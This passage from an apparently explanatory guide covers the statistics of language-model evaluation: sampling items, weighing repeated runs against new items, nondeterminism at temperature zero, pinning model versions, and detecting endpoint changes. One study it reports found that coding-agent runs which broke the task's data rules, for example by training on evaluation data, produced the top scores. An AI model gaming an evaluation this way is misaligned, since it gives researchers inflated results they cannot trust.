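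A researcher can also use past results after drawing the items. The regression estimator did this with B's full results to correct A's score, and a prediction-powered estimate does it with the results of many earlier models. The researcher first uses those models' answers to predict the new model's result on each of the 1,000 items. Suppose the predictions average 75.3% over all 1,000 items and 78% over her 100 random items. If the new model actually scores 80% on those 100, the predictions were 2 points too low there, so she adds 2 points to 75.3% and reports 77.3%.

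AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), the last method in the table, works this way. It uses the random sample to estimate the average error of the predictions, so in large samples bad predictions fail to improve the result but don't bias it. The share of the variance that the method can remove is roughly the squared correlation between predicted and actual item scores. A correlation of 0.5 removes about a quarter of the variance, which has the same effect as testing a third more items. For stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, but its average advantage was small and nearly disappeared at 200 items.

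Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) combined the two ideas in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. Their method predicts the new model's answers, uses the predictions to choose the next question, and corrects the estimate so the confidence interval remains valid in large samples. It needed as few as one-fifth as many questions as uniform sampling to get an interval of the same width. The gain again depends on how well past models' results predict the new one's.

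*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same prediction model and adds an interval that remains valid even if the evaluator checks it after every answer and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary interval.

Arawjo recommends correcting a judge model's grades with a random sample of human labels, which also produces a prediction-powered estimate. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that raw grades ranked models poorly on a benchmark of human preferences, and that calibrating the grades first helped substantially. With 100 labels, its 90% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time on one benchmark and 93% on another.

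### Why agent benchmarks compress so little

A 100-fold saving would help most with agent runs, which cost the most. Ndzomga (2026) achieved a 1.8- to 3.3-fold saving on seven benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which Hugging Face rounds to 2 to 3.5.

Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts. In item response theory (IRT), the information an item gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A task with a 50% chance is therefore about five times as informative as one with a 5% chance. On the seven benchmarks, rankings from the reduced sets correlated with the full rankings at about 0.90 to 0.99.

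These benchmarks contain only 45 to 307 tasks, not thousands, so there is little to cut. Their tasks also have less in common. The average correlation between two tasks' results was only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web and at most 0.30 on the others, so one task can rarely represent many. There are also few past results to learn from, since most of the benchmarks have results for only 13 to 38 agents.

Scaffolds add to the difficulty because the same model can succeed on different tasks when different code runs it. When Ndzomga used the best selection method for each benchmark to predict scores for agents with a new scaffold, the predictions explained 65% of the variation, down from 90% when the source data included other agents with that scaffold. The predicted ranking was much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92, so Ndzomga advises reporting ranks rather than scores from the reduced set.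 But a high correlation across all agents can hide errors in ranking those with similar scores, as Yauney and colleagues found for ordinary benchmarks.

Random subsets of the same size were less dependable. On Online Mind2Web, their correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.81 and fell to 0.54 in the worst draw, compared with 0.92 for the mid-range tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where Ndzomga had results for 101 agents, the two approaches did equally well on average.

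The method fails if few tasks are of medium difficulty, and SciCode has only four such tasks out of 65. The method also needs full-benchmark results from 5 to 10 agents. A full run of Online Mind2Web has a median price of $276, so ten runs cost $2,760. At a saving of $189 per later agent, it takes about 15 agents to recover that cost. If the full results are already public, the method saves money from the first agent.

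### Random or selected?

A researcher who wants to publish a score should draw her items at random, with known probabilities. This is especially important if the model is stronger than the source models or of a different kind. Random items are also better when she can afford about 250 or more, because choosing informative items then helps little. If she has good past results, she can use them to set the probabilities or to correct the estimate.

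A selected subset is reasonable when an evaluator can afford fewer than 100 items, has full results from many similar models, and wants only a rough ranking, such as for choosing which models to test properly. She should first check that the gap she cares about is larger than the minimum detectable difference for a subset of that size. For agents, she can run only the tasks of mid-range difficulty to place a new agent on an existing leaderboard, and repeat the full benchmark when a much stronger agent is released.

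## Dividing the budget between more items and repeated runs

However the researcher picks her items, she can send each one to the model once or several times. If she can pay for 200 calls, she could test 200 items once each or 50 items four times each. If she wants to estimate the model's average accuracy, she should nearly always test the 200 items. Repeats are worth paying for in a few situations, such as when she has run out of items or wants to know how consistent the model is.

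### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

One cause is the random choice of tokens at any temperature above zero, which can send two runs down different routes to different answers.

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, but replies can still differ because the scores vary slightly between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the computer rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰.

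*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions changes between calls. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The researcher's prompt may share the server with 5 other requests in one call and 50 in the next. The scores then differ in their last digits, and where two tokens are nearly tied, the model can choose a different one. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply can differ too.

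The company sent an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines made the model slower. In a separate speed test, the best version of them took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

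Anyone who runs an open model can now get repeatable outputs with a similar trade-off. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for serving open models. In 50 trials of one prompt, SGLang gave as many as 18 different outputs without the mode and only one with it. Customers of paid APIs can't turn on such a mode.

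In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight sets of questions at temperature zero, and accuracy differed by up to 15% between identical runs. On 100 college math questions, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it didn't write the same text in all ten runs for any of them. A small Llama model that they ran on their own machines, without the usual speed optimizations, gave identical results every time.

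Scores vary less between repeated runs when the test is larger. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, ran a 1,540-question test six times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. On a 100-question subset, one more or one fewer correct answer moves the score by one percentage point.

### Seeds and low temperatures

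Some APIs accept a seed, which fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens but doesn't remove the rounding differences in the tokens' scores. Atil and colleagues fixed the seed in all their runs and still got the variation described above. Seed support depends on the provider and the model, so the researcher has to check the current reference page for the exact model she is testing. Even a seed that worked perfectly would only repeat one random draw, so she would learn nothing about how other draws might have turned out.

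Lowering the temperature has a different drawback, because it changes what she is measuring. In the coding study *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the open model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, with the same scaffold. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and gives an example in which it doesn't help. Suppose a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50%, and always gets the others wrong. The variance of one answer to a randomly drawn question is 1/4 both before and after the change, so the score from a single run is no more precise, and she can no longer improve it by averaging several runs.

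When a model doesn't accept a temperature setting, repeated runs can at least show how much its score varies. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times for this reason and got a success rate close to 96% each time.

### Why new items usually beat repeats

Each item has its own chance p of a correct answer. The between-item variance measures how much p differs from item to item. The within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the items, and it measures how much the result changes from run to run. For n random items with K independent runs each,

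SE = √(between-item variance/n + within-item variance/(nK)).

Suppose the two variances are 0.10 and 0.06. They add up to 0.16, which equals the 0.8 × 0.2 in the simple formula for a model with 80% accuracy. An interval from a single run per item therefore already includes run-to-run variation, so the researcher doesn't need to widen it. The table shows her options for 200 calls.

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
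|---|---|---|
| 200 items, once each | √(0.10/200 + 0.06/200) | 2.8 points |
| 100 items, twice each | √(0.10/100 + 0.06/200) | 3.6 points |
| 50 items, four times each | √(0.10/50 + 0.06/200) | 4.8 points |

A new item reduces both terms, while a repeat reduces only the second. Even with unlimited repeats, 50 items would give a standard error of 4.5 points.

An evaluator can estimate how much of the variance lies within items and how much between them by running a random sample of items twice. If the model answers an item correctly with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the within-item variance. Half the share of items on which the runs disagree therefore estimates the average within-item variance. If 12 of 100 items change between right and wrong, the estimate is 0.06.

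Real models often vary less than this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Within-item variance was kept small by the low temperature (0.3) and by the choice of problems, which were mostly very easy or very hard for the models. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which repeated data science tasks, found substantial variation in charts and hypothesis tests, particularly on medium and hard tasks.

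If she repeats items, she should average the runs of each item first and calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating 50 items with four runs each as 200 independent results would give a standard error of 2.8 points instead of the correct 4.8. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake made their intervals for the models' performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been.

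### When repeats are worth paying for

Once the researcher has run all 1,000 items, any further runs must be repeats. If she is estimating accuracy on the benchmark itself, the between-item term disappears, and the standard error from one run of each item is √(0.06/1,000), or 0.8 points, which gives a margin of about ±1.5 points. Four runs of each item would halve the margin and raise the cost from about $203 to $810.

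Repeats help more when she compares two models on a benchmark with no unused items left. Pairing already removes much of the variation in difficulty between items, so run-to-run variation makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. In the earlier comparison of A and B on 100 items, the variance of the difference was 0.176. If each model has a within-item variance of 0.06, run-to-run variation accounts for 0.12 of that total. Unlimited repeats would then reduce the standard error of the difference from 4.2 to 2.4 points, but would reduce the standard error of A's own score only from 4.0 to 3.2.

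Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern across many benchmarks and pairs of models. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 8 points for a paired test on single runs to be significant. With enough repeats, a difference of 2 to 4 points would be enough. But when unused items are available at the same price, a fixed number of calls gives more precision on new items than on repeats, even for comparisons.

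New items may also cost far more than calls, for example when experts have to write them. Suppose a new item costs $20 to write and check, and a call costs 20 cents. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per item as

K = √((within-item variance × cost of an item)/(between-item variance × cost of a call)).

With the variances above, this is √((0.06 × 20)/(0.10 × 0.20)), or about eight. The exact number matters little, since four runs per item would make the standard error only about 1.5% larger for the same total budget.

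A few repeats can also show that a gap between models is too small to mean anything. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly change a web application, ran its closed models three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had standard deviations of about 0.025 between runs, so the gap of 0.001 between them in the main results was noise. Fable 5's grades varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Three runs give only a coarse estimate of this spread. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the estimate.

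### Repeats that aren't independent

The formula assumes that the model generates a new reply for every run. Many harnesses save replies and return the saved copy when the same prompt is sent again. This is useful after a crash, but it makes all four runs of an item identical, so the model looks completely consistent. The researcher should switch this off and check that each run has its own response identifier and charge. Prompt caching does not cause this problem, because the model still generates a new reply.

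Failed calls have the opposite effect and can make a steady model look erratic. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) repeated an attack on a test system 100 times with Claude, and 8% of the calls failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The paper attributes most of the variation between Claude's runs to these errors. The harness also omitted the temperature setting, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0 instead of the planned 0.3.

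### Average accuracy, one success and every success

Two models with the same average accuracy can behave very differently when used repeatedly. Suppose model C always solves 6 of 10 tasks and never the other 4, while model D has a 60% chance of solving each task. With three independent tries per task, the results are as follows.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
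| At least one success in three tries | 60% | 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% |
| Success in all three tries | 60% | 0.6³ = 21.6% |

Papers call the second measure pass@k and the third pass^k, where k is the number of tries. Pass@k is relevant if the user can recognize a correct result, for instance by running tests on a program. Pass^k matters when a single failure is serious and nobody checks the results. A single run of each task can't distinguish C from D.

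To estimate these measures, the researcher runs each task m times and counts the successes, c. The share of groups of k runs that contain only successes is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from c. With 3 successes in 5 runs and k = 2, the share is 3/10, or 30%. One of the 10 pairs contains only failures, so the estimate for at least one success is 90%. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% would give 36% for two successes, but this method overestimates on average. The researcher then averages the results over tasks.

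The gaps are large for real agents. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try, 52.9% at least once in five tries and only 15.5% in all five, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. Hugging Face cites an agent whose score on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. If the agent had had the same 60% chance on every task, it would have solved fewer than 2% of them all eight times, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

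### Repeated runs of coding agents

Small differences between runs can grow over an agent's many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B on the same software problem at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", looked through a whole directory and solved the problem.

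One study ran each of 12 setups (three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures) ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each setup's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and temperature zero didn't reduce the variation. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. These counts apply to performance on those 500 tasks and don't account for uncertainty about whether the better agent would also perform better on other software problems.

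For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a within-item variance of about 0.11, roughly half of the total, compared with a quarter for the median model of Zhou and colleagues. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for agents like this one than for single replies, but a new task, if available at the same price, is still more useful than a repeat.

A team that cares about only one task can spend its budget only on repeated runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, running six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. They scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from typical runs of a single combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best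 and worst combinations' average scores. With three runs of each, a comparison favored the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Three runs were still useful for getting a better program, because choosing the best of three on a separate set of flights raised the median score by 0.0081. The authors first excluded runs that broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the flights meant for evaluation. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke these rules, but they included the seven highest scores, so a researcher who reported the best run without checking for violations would have published a result from a run that broke the rules.

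### Using disagreements to narrow the interval

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* how a few repeated runs can narrow the interval when a budget covers every item once with a little left over. They took 880 coding tasks from LiveCodeBench, each with five planned runs, and aimed to estimate the average result of all 4,400 runs from only 1,100 outputs.

The method picks one of the five runs at random for every task, and a second run for 220 randomly chosen tasks. It averages the results within each task and then across tasks, and counts how many of the 220 pairs disagree. If few do, the unobserved runs probably agree with the observed ones, so the estimate should be close to the average over all five runs of every task.

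Cheng and colleagues compared this with drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs uniformly at random, using recorded results from 16 model configurations. Their interval was narrower on average for 15 of them, with a median reduction of 30.6%. A uniform draw misses about 24% of the tasks entirely and runs others two or more times, so covering every task gives a better estimate even without repeats. But the interval was then typically 56% wider than the uniform one, because one result per task doesn't show whether the other four runs went differently. Repeating 15 tasks made the two intervals roughly equal in width, and going from 220 repeats to 440 made little further difference.

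If the evaluator chooses the runs at random before seeing any results, the interval contains the average of the 4,400 planned runs in at least 95% of such draws, whatever the results are. This guarantee doesn't extend to other coding tasks or to a changed model. To cover new runs of the same 880 tasks, the interval would have to be about 2 points wider on each side and the runs would have to be independent, and the guaranteed coverage would fall to 90%.

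The method works best when repeated runs mostly agree. In these records, which come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the median configuration had the same result in all five runs on 89% of tasks. The method did badly on agents given up to two attempts at a task, giving a narrower interval than uniform sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons. A version that skips some tasks gave wider intervals than uniform sampling for every model at all four budgets where it was tried, so it doesn't help a researcher who can afford to run only a tenth of her benchmark.

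### What repetition costs

Repeating an evaluation multiplies its whole cost. By the earlier estimate, eight passes through the $40,000 Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost $320,000. Hugging Face estimates that eight PaperBench runs of a single agent would cost more than $75,000, and the result would still be based on 20 papers. By April 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

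For a much smaller extra cost, about $10,000, the leaderboard could rerun a random quarter of its tasks once and use the disagreements between the two runs to estimate the within-item variance. Measuring how often an agent succeeds eight times in a row would still require paying for at least eight runs.

The choice of agent can affect cost as much as the number of runs does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the flight-delay task cost $0.08 per run with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code on the same endpoint, mostly because of differences in prompt caching.

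## Fixing the model version and checking whether the endpoint has changed

The calculations about repeated runs assumed that the model stayed the same between runs. A researcher using a paid API cannot fully verify this. Suppose she reruns her 100 items three months later and the model gets 72 right instead of 80. The drop could be run-to-run variation, or it could come from an endpoint change, meaning a systematic change in what the endpoint returns, whatever its cause. She can make an endpoint change less likely by requesting a specific model snapshot. She can also test for one, although the obvious test is weak.

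### What a pinned name fixes

Pinning a version means sending the name of a snapshot instead of an alias, which the provider moves to newer snapshots on its own schedule. In 2025 Anthropic said that it typically moved its aliases within a week of a new snapshot's release. OpenAI can take longer, judging by *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on its developer forum. The thread also quotes OpenAI's 2023 explanation that customers may want to pin because performance on some tasks may get worse with a new version, even though most of OpenAI's measurements improve.

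The same prompt can therefore work differently on two snapshots with nearly the same name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. *Backward compatibility*, a copy of a page from OpenAI's API reference, says developers should expect this and recommends pinned versions. But when Mahmoudi and colleagues scanned 200 open-source programs that call language models, they found that 72 (36%) had at least one call without a pinned version.

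In 2025, Anthropic's guide *Choosing a model* stated that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change". The company now promises only to keep the weights fixed. This is more realistic, because a reply depends on much more than the weights.

A provider can change an endpoint by storing the model's weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves their memory use but slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The provider can also add instructions before the customer's prompt or change how much the model reasons by default.

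Requests may also go to different machines from one call to the next. On Amazon's and Google's cloud services, Anthropic's customers can choose between global endpoints, which send requests wherever there is capacity, and regional ones, which keep them in one geographic area. A regional endpoint probably narrows the range of machines, but it guarantees only the location. The researcher can remove one of these uncertainties by setting the reasoning effort in every call, but she can't control the others.

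### The dispute over GPT-4

The best-known evidence of changing models comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 by asking each to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, using 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June snapshot skipped the steps and just answered yes or no. Over the same months, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

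Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had declined. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the paper showed a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. A capability is something the model can do given a suitable prompt, and it comes mostly from the long and expensive first stage of training. Behavior is what the model does in response to a particular prompt, and providers regularly adjust it with cheaper additional training.

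The paper's first version tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". They thought neither snapshot was testing for divisors. They also objected to the paper's coding test, which checked whether the whole reply would run as a program. The June snapshot put extra text around its code, so it failed even where the code might have been correct.

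Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, which gave the 84.0% and 51.1% above. These figures seem to contradict the reply, since a model that always guessed "prime" would get only 50%. The two groups probably got different results because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only those three divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would score 91% on their test. The March snapshot's 84% is therefore weak evidence that it could recognize primes.

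The June result also depends heavily on the mix of primes and composites. That snapshot identified nearly all the composites but only about 12 of the 500 primes, so it would have scored about 2% on primes alone and nearly 100% on composites alone. Accuracy also fell less with a different prompt, from 59.6% to 51.0% when Chen and colleagues asked for a bare yes or no.

The study illustrates the risk of calling an alias. If the alias had moved from one snapshot to the other between a researcher's two runs, her score could have dropped by 33 points because the new version handled one sentence of her prompt differently. The study isn't evidence that a pinned model drifted, because OpenAI had released the two snapshots under different names.

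### Tracking a model over months and over days

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) followed models for much longer. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, they asked GPT models the same questions at intervals over 18 months. The models had to predict a material's bandgap, which determines how well the material conducts electricity. For each model, the table gives the average prediction error in electronvolts and the largest departure from that average on any date.

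| Model | Average error | Largest departure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| GPT model with extra training on the task | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% figure to an endpoint change on November 20, 2024. A GPT-4o snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, has the same date in its name, which suggests that the model name they were calling had switched to a new version. The match isn't conclusive, because an alias may switch to a snapshot some time after its release. If this explanation is right, pinning the version would have prevented the largest jump in the study. The smaller figures are harder to interpret because the study doesn't separate endpoint changes from ordinary run-to-run variation.

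A model may show no visible change over a few days. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) had agents search simulated particle collisions for a hidden signal, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. The averages stayed fairly stable, although the API responded faster at the weekend. Each configuration had only 16 runs, up to five of which failed on a given day, and the successful runs varied widely, so the test could have caught a sharp drop in performance but not a small one.

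### Faults in the serving software

Pinning the model version doesn't protect against faults in the provider's systems. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of replies from several Claude models while their names and weights stayed the same. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another, which lasted up to nine days depending on the model, corrupted token generation on servers that use Google's chips. The third, an error in the compiler that translates programs into chip instructions, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

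Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and says that it holds them to strict standards of equivalence. Bugs that affected Claude in 2025 produced different symptoms on different machines, which made them hard to trace. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, lists the API among the affected services and dates the start of one bug to August 5, about a month before the company opened an investigation. A researcher who tested Sonnet 4 in mid-August therefore had no official warning.

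A fault of this kind would be very hard to detect in a small evaluation. Suppose the model normally gets 80% right and the fault halves its accuracy on the affected requests. Even in the worst hour, the expected score would be 0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 40% = 73.6%, which is inside the researcher's interval of 71.1% to 86.7% for her 80 correct answers.

Which product she tests also matters, as a case from spring 2026 shows. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to changes in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in two related products. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction limiting text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100.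 It had reversed all three changes by April 20.

The API did not change, so users who called Claude Opus 4.6 from their own harness were unaffected, but those who ran the same model inside Claude Code got a different agent in late March than in February. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set. Since Anthropic initially missed a drop of this size, an outsider with 100 items is unlikely to detect one.

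Anyone who evaluates a product built on a language model, such as Claude Code, should record the product's version number as well as the model's name. These two details may still not identify every model involved. Users quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* noticed that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that this is visible only in detailed logs.

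### Why a small benchmark misses most changes

The natural way to check for a change is to run the same items again and compare the scores. In the opening example, the score fell from 80 to 72. Suppose the model got 14 items wrong that it used to get right, and 6 right that it used to get wrong. McNemar's test, which the researcher used earlier to compare two models, gives the probability that 20 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6. That probability is about 12%, so a fall of eight points isn't significant. With 20 changed items, she would need a split of at least 15 to 5, or a fall of ten points, for the result to be significant.

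Many of those 20 items would probably have changed anyway. In the earlier example of run-to-run variation, 12 of 100 items switched between right and wrong when the researcher sent them twice to an unchanged model. This variation makes a small real change hard to detect. If 13% of items switched, detecting a true fall of two percentage points with 80% power would take about 2,500 items by the formula for paired comparisons.

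Accuracy is also a crude way to detect change. If the model used to answer a question with 19 and now answers 23, and both are wrong, the score stays the same. The score can also stay the same when replies become half as long. Comparing the replies themselves is a better test.

A researcher can check whether an endpoint has changed by sending a few prompts many times each, as long as the change affects the replies to those prompts. For estimating accuracy, by contrast, new items were usually a better use of money than repeated runs.

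### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) use the term model equality testing for checking whether two endpoints, or one endpoint on two dates, give the same probability to each possible reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and use it with 25 prompts. For each prompt, they collect ten replies of up to 50 tokens on each date, at temperature 1.

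The test then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt, position by position, and measures how often the tokens differ. If the endpoint hasn't changed, two replies from different dates should be about as similar as two from the same date. If they are clearly less similar, the endpoint has probably changed. The method needs only the text of the replies, so it works on any endpoint. But it takes 500 calls, and it can miss subtle changes because replies at temperature 1 already vary a lot.

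### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the text together with the logarithm of the probability of each of the most likely next tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. A log-probability of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61%, and one of −3 to a probability of 5%. Evaluators can use these values to detect a small shift in the model long before it changes an answer.

Log-probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed, for the same reason that replies vary at temperature zero. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each one as a noisy measurement in their test.

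1. On the first date, send the single letter "x" ten times and ask for one token of output each time, together with the log-probabilities.
2. Do the same on the later date.
3. For each token that appears in any of the lists, average its log-probability on each date. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that list, since the missing one can't be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

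The result of the last step is

S = (1/number of tokens) × Σ |average on first date − average on later date|.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 on the first date and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 on the later one. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S = 0.2.

The tester uses a permutation test to check whether 0.2 is more than noise. She pools the 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S, repeating this thousands of times. If the endpoint hasn't changed, S for the real split by date should be similar to S for the random splits. If only 3 in 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and she concludes that the endpoint has changed.

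Chauvin and colleagues compared this test with two others, the comparison of whole replies and a conventional benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, each asked ten times per date. They used 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models, made, for example, by training a model on a few more conversations or deleting some of its weights. The last column of the table shows how well each method distinguished altered copies from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are based on the prices they used for GPT-4.1.

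| Method | Calls per test | Cost per test | Cost of sampling hourly for a year | Accuracy of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 2,000 | $0.75 | $332 | 0.88 |
| Whole replies to 25 prompts | 500 | $0.33 | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 20 | $0.0003 | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The hourly figures assume one reply per prompt every hour. The log-probability test could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. The algebra questions could reliably detect a change only when about one weight in 16 was deleted, and the comparison of whole replies only when half the weights were.

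The algebra benchmark did much better than the fall from 80 to 72 would suggest, because it uses 1,000 answers per date and compares accuracy on each question separately. The comparison can show that a model has improved on some questions and got worse on others, even if its overall accuracy is the same. At 75 cents, the benchmark is a realistic choice for someone who needs a single check and whose model answers with a letter. With long replies at 20 cents each, the same 2,000 calls would cost $400.

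Because their test was cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could run it every hour for more than four months on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Public weights don't guarantee a stable endpoint, because the company that hosts the model chooses the software and the numerical precision and can change both without telling anyone. The other three changes included one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to a GPT-4o endpoint run by Microsoft's Azure. The 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself had no changes.

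The project monitored endpoints for a combined 42.8 endpoint-years and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At this rate, an evaluation that takes two days has about a 0.5% chance of containing a change, while two evaluations six months apart have about a 35% chance of one between them. The project found no suspected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years on OpenAI's own endpoints, which is compatible with any rate up to about 0.4 a year. These estimates leave out changes too small to trigger the strict alarm, and no provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. Two companies told Chauvin and colleagues that they couldn't share details, though one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

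The method's main weakness is that most endpoints don't support it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes calls on to more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities.

### Border inputs

A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost exactly the same score.

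At very low temperatures, a small change to the model can make one of two tied tokens come up almost every time. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each comes up half the time, and a change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share rises only to 50.25%. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, because the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If one token is far ahead to begin with, the same change has no visible effect at either temperature.

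Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding makes them fairly common. In the B3IT method, the tester looks for ties by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that don't always get the same reply. She then sends five of them 50 times each to record how often each token comes up. For every later check, she sends each of the five only three times.

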